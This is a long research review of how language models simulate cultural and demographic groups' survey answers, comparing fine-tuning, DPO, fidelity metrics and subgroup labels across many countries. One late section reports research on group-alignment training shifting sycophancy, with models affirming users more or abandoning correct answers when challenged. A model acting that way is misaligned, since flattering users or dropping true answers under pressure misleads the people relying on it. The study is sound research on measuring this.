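Ziaei estimated how much the best possible single guesses for each persona would vary, using six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries. The personas were richer than usual, describing a person's values, trust in others and religion in about 60 words. The best guesses would have about 31% of the standard deviation of people's real answers. After preference training on survey answers, the most accurate model, with 70 billion parameters, gave answers with 50% of that standard deviation, so by this standard its answers were not too uniform overall.

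Countries differed widely around this average. The model kept 70% to 87% of the human spread in the five Western countries, but only 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. In those three, its answers lacked differences that the personas supported. In the Western countries, its answers varied more than the best guesses would, so some of that variety probably had little to do with the individuals it was imitating.

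Ziaei also tested whether the temperature of zero was responsible for the narrow spread. Raising it to 1 changed only 3.7% of the model's answers and increased the spread from 50% to 51% of the human figure. The model had come to put nearly all its probability on one answer to each question, so sampling could not restore the variety.

The most accurate model got 57.9% of the answers right. Giving the most common answer to each question overall would have scored 52.6%, and giving the most common answer in each country would have scored 63.2%, although the latter figure benefits from using the test answers themselves. A table with one answer per question for each country could therefore be more accurate than a fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters, even though it would show no variation within countries.

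### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models lose diversity because neural networks tend towards low-rank solutions, in which their internal activity varies along only a few independent directions. If pre-training has already used most of the available directions, they argue, fine-tuning has to fit every culture into the few that remain. The strong signals from common answers then crowd out the weaker ones from smaller groups.

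To look for this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons (the network's units) in each layer for every question, pooled them across questions, and compared the pools from before and after training. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in the original pool remained after training. For most models, the newly active neurons numbered less than half of the original pool.

This shows that the models processed the questions differently after training, but a count of active neurons does not measure rank. The smaller pool of active neurons may be a result of the uniform answers rather than their cause, since a model that gives everyone the same answer has less to distinguish. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causes.

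Two other results make a strict bottleneck less likely. LoRA allows only low-rank changes to a model's weights, yet Cao and colleagues used it to bring models closer to whole answer distributions. And when Ziaei used ordinary fine-tuning on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy rose by 14.5 points, while the spread of its answers fell only from 73% to 68% of the human spread. I think it is more likely that training teaches a model the best guess for each persona, which is often the same because the personas explain so little. This would not explain the cases in which models settled on a minority's answer.

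Models may lose more variety in general post-training than in cultural training. Ziaei followed one family of models through general post-training. The pre-trained Llama 3.1 70B had 122% of the human spread, and teaching it to follow instructions cut this to 59% while adding less than one point of accuracy. The model had the same spread for Western and non-Western countries before that step, but afterward it had 81% of the human spread for Western countries and 43% for non-Western ones.

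### Three ways to get the same accuracy

Da Silva and colleagues designed a measure called population fidelity to test whether a model varies its answers for the right groups, which a score for variety cannot show. The measure compares answer distributions for whole groups, which also avoids using disagreement between individuals as the target.

They divided World Values Survey respondents from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States into 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The questions were about happiness, political position, religious attendance and trust in other people. In the formulas below, sᵢ is the survey's answer distribution for group i, mᵢ is the model's, and d is the normalised earth mover's distance.

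accuracy = 1 − average of d(sᵢ, mᵢ)

A = median of d(mᵢ, mⱼ) / median of d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

adaptability = A or 1/A, whichever is smaller

structure = rank correlation between d(sᵢ, sⱼ) and d(mᵢ, mⱼ), or 0 if it is negative

fidelity = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

Accuracy measures how close the model's answers are to each group's answers. Adaptability compares the size of the differences between groups in the model's answers with their size in the survey, and doubling the differences lowers the score as much as halving them. Structure measures whether the groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model's answers. If any of the three is zero, fidelity is zero.

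All three are necessary, as an invented example with three equally large groups shows. On a scale from 0 to 10, group A averages 4, group B averages 5 and group C averages 6, each with a standard deviation of 1.3. Three models reproduce the overall distribution of answers exactly but get the groups wrong. The first gives every group the same answers, the second keeps the groups in order but puts their averages too far apart, and the third swaps the answers of B and C.

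| | Distance A–B | Distance A–C | Distance B–C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | | | |
| Same answers for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated differences | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| B and C swapped | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three models have the same accuracy, so accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that ignores group differences from one that exaggerates or misplaces them. The combined score, however, depends on a value judgment. It gives 0.82 to the model that exaggerates every difference and zero to the model that treats everyone alike, but someone worried about stereotypes might prefer the second model.

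With real models, da Silva and colleagues evaluated 164 combinations of model version, question and method of collecting answers. Median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Using the average over all groups as the answer for every group was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 cases. High accuracy mostly meant that a model's answers were near the overall average.

More variety did not usually mean better structure, either. Among models without cultural fine-tuning, 43 of 52 results showed smaller differences between groups than the survey did, and the other nine showed larger ones. Only one of those nine had a structure score above 0.1.

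Sampling noise must account for some of the poor structure. The groups average about 39 respondents, and some have only 20. On a question with two options, two groups of 39 drawn from identical populations would typically differ by about 8 percentage points by chance. Even a perfect model could not match distances that are partly random. Better scores are possible, however. On religious attendance, GPT-5.6 Terra reached a fidelity of 0.73, and so did Muse-Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, after training on Mexican answers.

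### CultureLLM in Germany and Mexico

da Silva and colleagues then used CultureLLM's method, which trains on one average answer per question, to fine-tune six open-weight models for Germany and for Mexico. None of the four test questions was in the training data. With two ways of collecting answers, this gave 48 before-and-after comparisons for each country. They also recorded each model's fit to the national centre, the average of the groups' answer distributions.

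| Change within the target country | Germany | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the national centre | −0.084 | +0.038 |
| Fidelity | −0.021 | −0.010 |
| Comparisons in which fidelity rose | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Median adaptability | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.42 |

For Mexico, the models' average answers moved closer to the national centre, but the models did not represent differences among Mexicans any more accurately. The change of −0.010 in fidelity is best treated as no change, since repeating a single comparison could change its result by more than that, and a slightly different version of the score puts the average change very close to zero. The loss of adaptability is clearer. Training on one answer per question made the models' answers for different groups within each country more alike.

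Training was supposed to bring the models closer to the centre, but for Germany it moved them further away. The centre combines surveys from the 1990s to 2018 and gives every group the same weight, so it is not an estimate of current German opinion, but that was also true for Mexico. Training on German answers raised fidelity about as often for the other four countries (38% of comparisons) as for Germany (37.5%).

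The averages combine very different results. On happiness, German training raised Gemma 4 31B's fidelity within Germany by 0.37 without changing its fit to the centre. It lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's fit to the centre by 0.16 and hardly changed its fidelity.

The training was also intensive, with at least 33 passes through the German examples and 45 through the Mexican ones. The researchers chose when to stop by testing the models on held-back examples, but these came from the same collection of rewordings as the training examples, so a model could score well by memorising the answers. Lighter training might narrow the differences between groups less.

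### Training on distributions and subgroups

da Silva and colleagues also tried training on answer distributions. They used one small model, Qwen3-VL 2B, with Cao and colleagues' country data and SubPOP's data on American subgroups. The table shows medians over four questions and two ways of collecting answers. An adaptability ratio (A) of 1 would mean that the groups differ as much in the model's answers as in the survey.

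| Training data | Adaptability ratio | Structure | Fidelity | Fit to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| CultureLLM, Germany | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| CultureLLM, Mexico | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Country distributions | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| American subgroup distributions | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Training on country distributions improved the fit to the centre and kept the differences between groups at about their original size, whereas CultureLLM's method removed much of the variation. When the researchers read answers to the trust question from next-token probabilities, the model trained on Mexican averages and the one trained on country distributions fitted the centre almost equally well (0.815 and 0.814), but their fidelity was 0 and 0.43 respectively.

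The comparison favored the country data, because that data included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five test countries. Even so, fidelity rose in only three of the eight cases, fell in three and stayed at zero in two.

The result for subgroups is more surprising, since SubPOP was the only one of these datasets to include differences between social groups. The model trained on SubPOP had lower fidelity than the untrained model in six of eight cases. Its fidelity rose only on religious attendance, the subject on which SubPOP's questions overlapped most with the test. SubPOP describes Americans by one trait at a time, while the test used combinations of traits in five countries. What this model learned about differences among Americans did not help it distinguish, for example, a retired German widow from a German student. A larger model, or subgroup data from the countries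 in the test, might do better.

### One shared pattern or several

All of the scores so far treat each question separately, so they miss how a person's answers fit together. Two countries could each split 60/40 on the same ten questions. In one, the same 60% of people are in the majority every time, so the country has two camps. In the other, everyone sides with the majority on about six questions, but which six varies from person to person. The answer distributions are identical, so a model could match all ten without showing which country it was describing.

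Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in anthropology in 1986. Researchers use it to examine whole sets of answers and test whether a population's answers form one shared pattern.

1. Calculate how strongly each pair of people's answers correlate across the questions.
2. Find the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. Its share of the total is λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N), where N is the number of people and each λ (an eigenvalue) measures the strength of one pattern, starting with the strongest.
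3. Give each person a "competence" score for how closely they follow that pattern.
4. Estimate the consensus answer to each question by averaging people's answers, with more weight on those with higher competence.

A single consensus is a reasonable description when the strongest pattern is much stronger than the next one, but not when the two are similar in strength. "Competence" here means agreement with the consensus, so a knowledgeable dissenter would get a low score.

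In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the method to 146 World Values Survey questions in ten countries. Five have little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five have more (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). Ten language models answered for each country using six versions of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. The researchers then compared the consensus among these sets with the consensus among real people.

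The table shows four of the twelve subjects. "Same answer" is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers matched after rounding. "Extra agreement" is the strongest pattern's share of the total among the models minus its share among people.

| Subject | Same answer, less diverse countries | Same answer, more diverse countries | Extra agreement, less diverse | Extra agreement, more diverse |
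|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.305 | −0.031 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly reached the same consensus as people but agreed on it more strongly than people did. On science and technology, they also agreed with each other, but usually on an answer that differed from the human consensus. Comparing average answers would reveal the mismatch on science and technology but miss the excess agreement on corruption and religion.

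The result for well-being may have little to do with culture. The questions ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. In countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, most people probably answer "never", which would produce strong agreement even without shared values. Well-being was also the only subject on which the extra agreement differed significantly between the two groups of countries, and those groups differ in wealth as well as ethnic diversity.

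The 60 sets of answers also don't simulate a population, because the prompts named a country but no age, religion or other personal trait, and every model answered at temperature zero. High agreement therefore shows that ten models represent a typical Peruvian in similar ways, but not how one of them would answer if prompted as a thousand different Peruvians.

Pothugunta and Lalor also use a version of the theory that could miss the division the theory is well suited to finding. If two camps give exactly opposite answers, a single pattern accounts for all the answers, and one camp scores positively on it while the other scores negatively. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence drops the sign, so both camps would appear to share one consensus, and the estimated consensus answer would fall somewhere between theirs.

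## Labels finer than the country

If one national label covers people who disagree, a developer could divide the country into smaller groups and label each one. The training data would then describe Malay Muslims instead of Singaporeans, or people in eastern India instead of Indians. This can help only if the groups give different answers and a survey reaches enough people to detect the difference. Training must also teach a model those differences without making it worse for everyone else.

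### Where groups in Singapore disagree

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* using answers from 2,012 people in Singapore to 214 World Values Survey questions. They divided the respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and then by every pair of these traits, producing groups such as Chinese Buddhists and men aged 25 to 34. They kept the 98 groups with at least 30 respondents. Most respondents belong to several of these groups.

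To find the topics that divide these groups, the researchers took each group's modal answer to a question and measured how widely the modal answers were spread over the options:

D = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) / log₂ min(S, C)

Here p(m) is the share of groups whose modal answer is m, S is the number of groups and C is the number of options. The score is 0 if every group has the same modal answer and approaches 1 as the modal answers spread evenly. For example, the question about how much people worry about a war involving their country has four options. Of the twelve groups formed by sex and age, the four groups of women aged 35 and over most often said "very much", and the other eight most often said "not much". The numerator is 0.918 and the denominator is log₂ 4, or 2, so the score is 0.46.

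Religion was the most divisive of the twelve topics, with an average score of 0.318, followed by science and technology at 0.292. Trust and membership of organisations scored lowest, at 0.084. On 49 of the 214 questions, the most common answer was the same in every group. Religion was more likely to rank high because four of the ten ways of dividing the population used it, and people of different faiths could be expected to differ on how often they attend services.

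The score also doesn't reflect how close a vote was. If 51% of one group and 49% of another agree with a statement, it counts as a disagreement even though the groups' answers are nearly identical. Tan and colleagues therefore also calculated the average earth mover's distance between the groups' full answer distributions. Religion still came first, with 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the other eleven topics scored only 0.036 to 0.081. Science and technology fell from second place to tenth. So outside religion, groups whose most common answers differ often have very similar answer distributions.

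Some of the differences in modal answers may be sampling errors. The researchers found almost no correlation (−0.007) between a group's size and the lead of its most popular answer over the second, and concluded that small samples were not creating the disagreement. But the same lead is less reliable in a small group. If the two most popular answers have 40% and 30% support, a sample of 30 will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, while a sample of 1,549, the number of Chinese respondents, almost never will.

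### Customs in Indian regions and Indonesian provinces

Customs may vary by region more than values do. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked 25 Indians, five each from the north, south, east, west and centre of the country, 611 open questions about everyday life. They counted a region as having an agreed answer if at least four of its five participants gave the same one. All five regions had an agreed answer on 132 questions, and all five agreed with each other on 52 of those (39.4%). Pairs of regions gave the same answer on 60% (south and east) to 68% (north and centre) of the questions on which both had an agreed answer.

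Some of these differences are plainly regional. Asked about games at harvest festivals, southerners named jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, and people from the centre named kite flying. All five regions shared an answer on only 1.8% of the questions about festivals and rituals, compared with 22.6% of those about traffic and transport. (These two percentages include questions on which some regions had no agreed answer.)

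The 39.4% is harder to interpret. The matching was strict, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. Groups of five can also differ by chance. In a country with no regional differences, 60% of people everywhere might give one answer and 40% another. Among five people chosen at random, at least four would give the first answer 34% of the time, and at least four would give the second 9% of the time. Two regions with agreed answers would then match 67% of the time, and five would all match 32% of the time. These figures are close to India's. The festival games show that India does have regional differences, but the overall percentages cannot show how much of the disagreement is regional.

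The participants often disagreed with others from their own region, too. Those from the west had no agreed answer to 42% of the 611 questions, and those from the east had none to 55%. A regional label would hide this disagreement, just as a national label hides differences between regions.

For *IndoCulture*, Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) asked two residents of each of eleven Indonesian provinces to write short scenes about local customs, each with one correct ending and two wrong ones. In one scene from North Sumatra, two colleagues cannot marry because their mothers share a clan name. The researchers classed 76% of the 2,429 scenes as specific to one province, with the share ranging from 58% in West Java to 90% in South Sulawesi. These percentages do not measure how often people in different provinces agree, because the writers had set out to describe local customs and people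 in different provinces did not answer the same questions.

In the Indonesian data, naming the province helped GPT-4 more than naming the country. The 2023 version of the model chose the correct ending 69.1% of the time with no location in the prompt, 71.8% when the prompt named Indonesia and 75.9% when it named the province. Most of the smaller models hardly benefited from either label. The effect could have been larger if some scenes had not already revealed the province, for example by mentioning traditional Acehnese clothing. Even with the province named, GPT-4 got 89% of the province-specific scenes right for Bali but only 64% for West Sumatra. Mahendra and colleagues suggest that tourism has produced more text about Bali.

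Without a regional label, a model may treat one part of a country as the whole. Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79 questions whose options came from different Indian regions, without naming the regions. Models that favored no region would have picked each region's answer about 20% of the time. These models picked central India's answer 25% to 29% of the time and western India's only 13% to 18%. To explain this, the researchers point to the dominance of Hindi in Indian web text and of Bollywood in the country's image.

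Even when the region was named, the models' free-text replies were fully correct only 13% to 21% of the time and partly correct in most other cases. Wordiness explains many of the partly correct replies. In a sample of 100 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 added too much to an otherwise correct answer.

### Training on Singapore's subgroups

Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters to give each group's most common answer. They trained the models on 50 groups, defined by a single trait or by sex and one other trait, and tested them on the other 48, which combined age with religion, age with ethnicity, or ethnicity with religion. Average accuracy on these unseen combinations rose from 45.0% to 62.4%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4.1, which had no such training. Gains ranged from 2.9 percentage points for Phi-4-mini to 36.4 for Sailor2, a model built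 for South-East Asian languages.

The researchers infer that the models learned to build a persona from its parts. But the test was easier than "unseen" suggests, because the questions and the respondents were the same as in training. For example, Malay Muslims were an unseen combination, but they make up 227 of the 236 Malays in the survey, and the models had trained on the Malays' modal answers. Similarly, 109 of the 111 Hindus are Indian.

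A model could also have improved by learning Singapore's most common answer to each question and giving it for every group. This is a real possibility because most of the gain in Cao and colleagues' country models survived when the prompt named the wrong country. Tan and colleagues do not report how accurate a single national answer would have been, so it is unclear how much of the 17.4 points depended on the subgroup labels.

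Little of the improvement carried over to conversation. When the models explained their views in ordinary prose, a judge model scored their win rate against GPT-4.1 at 24% before training and 25% after. Training also removed refusals. For all 98 groups, Llama 3.2 3B had originally refused to rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, but after training it always gave a number.

The models initially matched Chinese, younger, male and Christian groups best. Training made accuracy more even across groups, but Tan and colleagues report that the gaps between groups widened when they measured how far each wrong answer was from the right one on the answer scale. They calculated each gap as the difference between the largest and smallest group error, divided by the largest. The average gap rose from 0.280 to 0.336.

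The gap grew because errors fell for everyone, which made the remaining differences larger in proportion. The table averages each unseen group's errors over the seven models.

| Groups defined by | Largest minus smallest error, before | After | As a share of the largest error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and ethnicity | 0.081 | 0.070 | 26% | 33% |
| Ethnicity and religion | 0.043 | 0.034 | 15% | 19% |
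| Age and religion | 0.107 | 0.078 | 34% | 37% |

The error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 for Malays aged 55 to 64, and from 0.239 to 0.145 for Chinese people aged 25 to 34. The drop was slightly larger for the Malays in absolute terms (0.098 against 0.094) but smaller as a proportion of their original error, so whether the gap widened depends on which comparison matters to the people affected. Among the three ethnic groups in the training data, the gap grew by either measure, from 0.028 to 0.034 in absolute terms, and Malays were still the worst served.

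The researchers acknowledge that the training target still has only one answer per question for each subgroup, so a Malay Muslim who disagrees with most Malay Muslims is no better represented than before.

### Correcting the worst errors can move them

A developer might prefer to train only on the groups that a model serves worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this with their 63 personas, which combine country, sex, age and education. They took models from three countries and asked each one, 100 times per persona, how important God is in that person's life. The table shows the average earth mover's distance between the models' answers and real ones. Slovakia stands in for Poland, which did not take part in Wave 7.

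| Personas from | Bielik 11B (Poland) | Gemma 3 12B (United States) | Qwen3 4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

No model fitted its home country best, and Qwen's fit to China was the worst in the table. Just over half of the Chinese respondents chose 1, the lowest of ten options, while Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 for them. The researchers suspect that preference training taught Qwen to avoid answers that might seem dismissive of religion.

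They also argue that China is easy for the other two models to match because its answers are concentrated. A model that gives low numbers will come close to most Chinese respondents, whereas Americans cluster at both ends of the scale. But their description of Gemma does not fit this explanation. They write that it answered 7 for nearly every persona, but a constant 7 would be at least 0.47 away from a population whose average answer is 2.8. To reach 0.199, Gemma must have given much lower answers for the Chinese personas.

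Bielik's five worst-served personas were all American, and four of the five were under 50. After Bielik was trained on these personas' most common answers to non-religious questions, the distance between its answers and theirs on the question about God fell by an average of 16.8%. But its fit to 20 of the 23 Chinese personas got worse, and the five worst-served personas were now all Chinese, four aged 65 or over and one aged 50 to 64. The largest error rose from 0.365, for an American man, to 0.439, for a Chinese man.

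An overall average would have hidden most of this. Across the 58 personas outside the training set, the average distance rose by only 0.019, which was not statistically significant. The fit to Slovak personas improved, which offset part of the damage to the Chinese ones. With the five target personas included, the average over all 63 still rose by about 0.013.

Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that LoRA shifted the model's answers in one direction for everyone. This is unsurprising, because the training data contained only American personas and nothing in it kept the model's answers for Chinese people low. Adding examples from the other countries might have prevented the damage, but the study did not test this.

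Qwen's results raise doubts about what either model learned. After training on its five worst-served personas, all Chinese, Qwen fit four of them less well. Its answers about God moved higher, further from the Chinese respondents and closer to the Americans. Bielik's answers had also moved higher after training on Americans. If training on the other survey questions simply taught both models to choose larger numbers, Bielik's improvement for Americans may have been luck. With only one test question, the study cannot rule this out.

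### Unequal gains from preference training

Preference training on groups has similar side effects. For *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (August 2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (not the *WORLDVALUESBENCH* team) trained four models of three to eight billion parameters for 13 groups of Americans, each defined by a single trait (party, sex, education, income or marital status). They turned 1,330 survey questions into conversational ones and wrote replies that argued for each option. In each training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for another option. Groups defined by the same kind of trait had the same questions and the same number of pairs.

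The test measured how often a model favoured its group's most common answer on 265 held-back questions. DPO improved every group's fit on average, but it also widened the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups for all five traits. The widening was statistically clear for party, sex and marital status but not for education or income. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much and overtook them. The groups therefore benefited unequally from equal amounts of training data. Some groups' answers may be further from the model's defaults or less consistent, so the unequal gains need not mean the method is unfair.

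The group labels mattered. On questions where groups had different modal answers, an untrained model matched a group 29.1% of the time on average. After DPO, a model matched its own group 40.6% of the time and the other groups 28.0%. If training had only taught the models which answers are popular in general, both figures would have risen.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for changes in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used seven measures. Three are ratings of replies to Reddit posts whose authors had, in the view of other users, behaved badly: how warmly the reply affirms the author, how fully it accepts the author's account, and how much it hedges. Two record how accuracy on factual questions changes when the user mentions a belief. The last two record what happens when the user challenges an answer, including how often a model abandons a correct one.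 None of these tests named a demographic group, and the researchers left out posts that revealed the author's relevant traits. For each measure k and group g, they calculated

shift = Sₖ(model trained for g) − Sₖ(original model).

The shifts differed by group and often went in opposite directions within one model. Training on Democrats' answers made replies to the Reddit authors more affirming in three of the four models, and training on Republicans' answers made them less affirming in all four. But the Democrat-trained models accepted the author's account less readily on average and gave up fewer correct answers when challenged. A developer who adapts a model to one group's opinions may therefore also change how it handles factual disputes with any user.

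Averaging the seven shifts hides much of this because opposite shifts cancel out. If one measure rises by 1 standard deviation and another falls by 0.8, their signed average is only 0.1, although the average size of the two changes is 0.9. Across all 156 versions tested, the average size of the changes was twice the size of the signed averages. Nine of the 52 DPO versions would have looked almost unchanged if judged by a single average, even though at least one measure in each had moved by more than one standard deviation.

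More affirming replies are not necessarily more sycophantic. A model that has learned one party's views on family obligations may respond differently to a family quarrel because of those views, and Zhao and colleagues caution that their measures cannot fully separate this from sycophancy. They also trained each version only once, so some differences between groups could be due to chance in training.

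### Averages that hide small groups

Preference training can produce a model that fits a small group's preferences badly without much effect on its overall score. Suppose a model agrees with 80% of 900 comparisons made by graduates and 50% of 100 made by people who left school early. It agrees with 77% of all 1,000 comparisons, but the two groups' rates average 65%.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, found this pattern in two datasets of people's preferences between model answers. They measured how much more probable a model made the preferred answer than the rejected one. After ordinary DPO, the education groups with the fewest comparisons tended to score below both kinds of average. The test sample had only 425 examples per dataset, so the scores for the smallest groups must rest on very few comparisons.

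Their method, MixDPO, tries to help such groups without labelling anyone. Ordinary DPO treats every preference as equally strong, by using one fixed number β for all of them. MixDPO assumes that strength varies and learns a distribution for β during training. The loss for each pair becomes

loss = −ln (average of σ(β × r) over the possible values of β).

Here r is how much training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one, which is the difference in square brackets in the earlier DPO formula. As before, σ turns a number into one between 0 and 1.

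On PRISM, a dataset designed to capture differences in values, MixDPO raised the measure of fit for demographic groups of every kind tested. It also raised the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against the same model before preference training, from 51.1% with ordinary DPO to 59.6% or 62.3%, depending on the shape chosen for the distribution of β. Imai and colleagues write that the method does not sacrifice overall performance, but the version that did best on PRISM did badly on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Pythia's win rate on that dataset fell from 69.3% with ordinary DPO to 58.2%, and a small Llama model's fell from 71.6% to 54.9%. The other version did slightly better than ordinary DPO for both models.

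MixDPO also assumes that people agree on which answers are better and differ only in how strongly they prefer them. This is a serious restriction when cultural groups want opposite things. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and the model strongly favours the answer that a person rejected (r = −30). This pair then has only about a sixth of the influence on training that it would have with β fixed at 0.1, because the formula treats the preference as probably weak. A minority that firmly disagrees with the majority could lose influence in this way, although the PRISM results show no sign of it.

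### Running out of respondents

Finer labels need more people than most surveys have. Tan and colleagues combined at most two traits at a time. Crossing all four would give

2 sexes × 6 age bands × 3 ethnicities × 7 religions = 252 groups,

or about eight of the 2,012 respondents in each, well below the study's minimum of 30. Even 30 is not many. If half of a randomly chosen group of 30 agree with a statement, the 95% margin of error is

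1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.18,

or about 18 percentage points. The table applies the same formula to other group sizes. It is only approximate for the smallest ones.

| Respondents in the group | Where this number comes from | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Each region in the Indian study | 44 points |
| 8 | Average with all four traits crossed in Singapore | 35 points |
| 10 | Minimum in the 63-persona study | 31 points |
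| 30 | Minimum in the Singapore study | 18 points |
| 384 | Needed for a margin of 5 points | 5 points |

Comparing two groups adds the uncertainty of both. With 30 people in each, the margin for the difference between them is about 25 points, so a survey could easily miss a gap of 15 points. Getting 384 people into each of the 252 groups would take nearly 97,000 respondents, even if they were spread evenly.

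Real populations are very uneven. Only 8 of the 21 combinations of ethnicity and religion in Singapore reached 30 respondents. The study dropped the survey's 15 Indian Protestants, 14 Indian Catholics and 8 Chinese Muslims. At that rate, a survey would need about 7,500 respondents to include 30 Chinese Muslims. Broad labels are also likely to describe these people worst, since most Chinese Singaporeans are not Muslim and most Muslims in Singapore are not Chinese.

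A model might be able to estimate a rare group's answers from those of more common groups. For example, it could estimate Chinese Muslims' answers by combining what it has learned about Chinese people and about Muslims. This works if the effects of ethnicity and religion add up, as the effects of social characteristics roughly did in the European study of which people's values models match. But researchers can check the estimates only where enough people have answered, so the estimates are hardest to check for rare groups, where they are most needed.

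### What traits reveal about one person

Even with unlimited respondents, demographic labels would leave most disagreement unexplained. Hu and Collier found that several traits together, including sex, age and education, explain less than 10% of the variation in most subjective tasks. Even at 10%, knowing these traits would reduce the typical error in guessing a person's answer by only about 5% (1 − √0.9). The European study of alignment with models also left more than half of the variation unexplained.

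Very fine labels can seem to do better than this by chance. If a researcher assigned 2,012 people to 252 groups at random, the group averages would still "explain", on average, 251/2,011, or about 12%, of the variation in their answers, even though the groups were meaningless. A developer who keeps adding traits will therefore see the labels fit the existing respondents better, and has to test the labels on new people to find out whether they help.

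Small models may not use even the limited information that traits provide. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Hu and Collier's finding that models with seven billion parameters captured almost none of the variation linked to personas, while a 70-billion-parameter model did much better. Most of the fine-tuning experiments on subgroups used models near the smaller size. Larger models might learn finer distinctions from the same data, but they still couldn't predict from traits alone how one Chinese Muslim differs from another. Information about each person's own values would probably help more, as the experiments with calibrated value personas suggested.

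## When people in one country disagree about values

Information about each user's values helps when people in a country differ, because a model can then answer each of them differently. A recipe app, for example, can suggest different breakfasts to different Singaporeans. The problem is harder when a model has to produce one answer for people who hold opposed views. A civics lesson for a school in Amman has to present women in politics somehow, and some parents may object however it does so. If the developers trained the model on a country label, they have partly decided whose view goes into the lesson, whether or not they meant to.

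### Do men make better political leaders?

CultureLLM uses "strongly agree" as its single "Arabic" answer to the World Values Survey's statement that men make better political leaders than women. Li and colleagues describe their Arabic answers as averages of Jordan's and Iraq's. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) summarizes earlier results from the same survey on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"). Jordan's average is 1.65, with a standard deviation of 0.86 (IHSN, *World Values Survey 2014, Wave 6*, 2021), and Iraq's is 1.78, with a standard deviation of 0.83 (IHSN, *World Values Survey 2013, Wave 6*, 2021). The average of the two countries is 1.72, which is closest to "agree" rather than "strongly agree". Li and colleagues cite a 2022 release of the survey, so their own averages may have been different.

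These figures also limit how many people can have chosen each option. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares who chose options 1 to 4, the figures for Jordan imply that

p₁ = 0.603 − p₄

p₃ + 3p₄ = 0.253

The second equation means that p₄ is at most 0.084, so between 52% and 60% of the Jordanians interviewed strongly agreed, a modest majority. The same calculation for Iraq gives 39% to 47%, a minority.

Arab Barometer, a research network that surveys the Middle East and North Africa, asks people whether "men are better at political leadership than women". The table compares men's and women's answers from Arab Barometer (2020) and adds national totals from the network's *Taking Arabs' Pulse* (2022).

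| Share who agree | Jordan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Women, 2018 | 71% | 71% |
| Men, 2018 | 78% | 73% |
| Everyone, 2018 | 75% | 72% |
| Everyone, 2021–22 | 66% | 69% |

Most women in both countries agreed too, so the Arabic label does not simply give men's opinion in place of women's. It leaves out dissenters of both sexes, a large group that is growing among women. *Gender Attitudes and Trends in MENA* (Roche, 2022) reports that 36% of women in Iraq rejected the statement in 2022, up from 28% ten years earlier. Men's views in Jordan and Iraq had not changed significantly since Arab Barometer's first surveys there.

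Men and women disagreed more clearly in Morocco. Nationally, 49% agreed and 48% disagreed, but 63% of men agreed and 61% of women disagreed. A model trained on Morocco's most common answer would learn "agree" because of a one-point lead, which is smaller than the survey's margin of error. Its answer would contradict most Moroccan women.

*Gender equality in Jordan* (Alhameedyeen, 2025) analysed Arab Barometer's 2,399 Jordanian interviews from 2022. It found that women agreed significantly less than men but education made no detectable difference, so dividing Jordanians by education would not help with this question.

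The answer also depends on the kind of leader. In the survey's seventh wave, 56% of Jordanians agreed that men make better business executives and 44% disagreed, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023). The average was 2.26, which rounds to "agree", although the most common answer was "disagree". A general rule that Jordanians prefer male leaders, based on the question about politics, would poorly predict their views on business.

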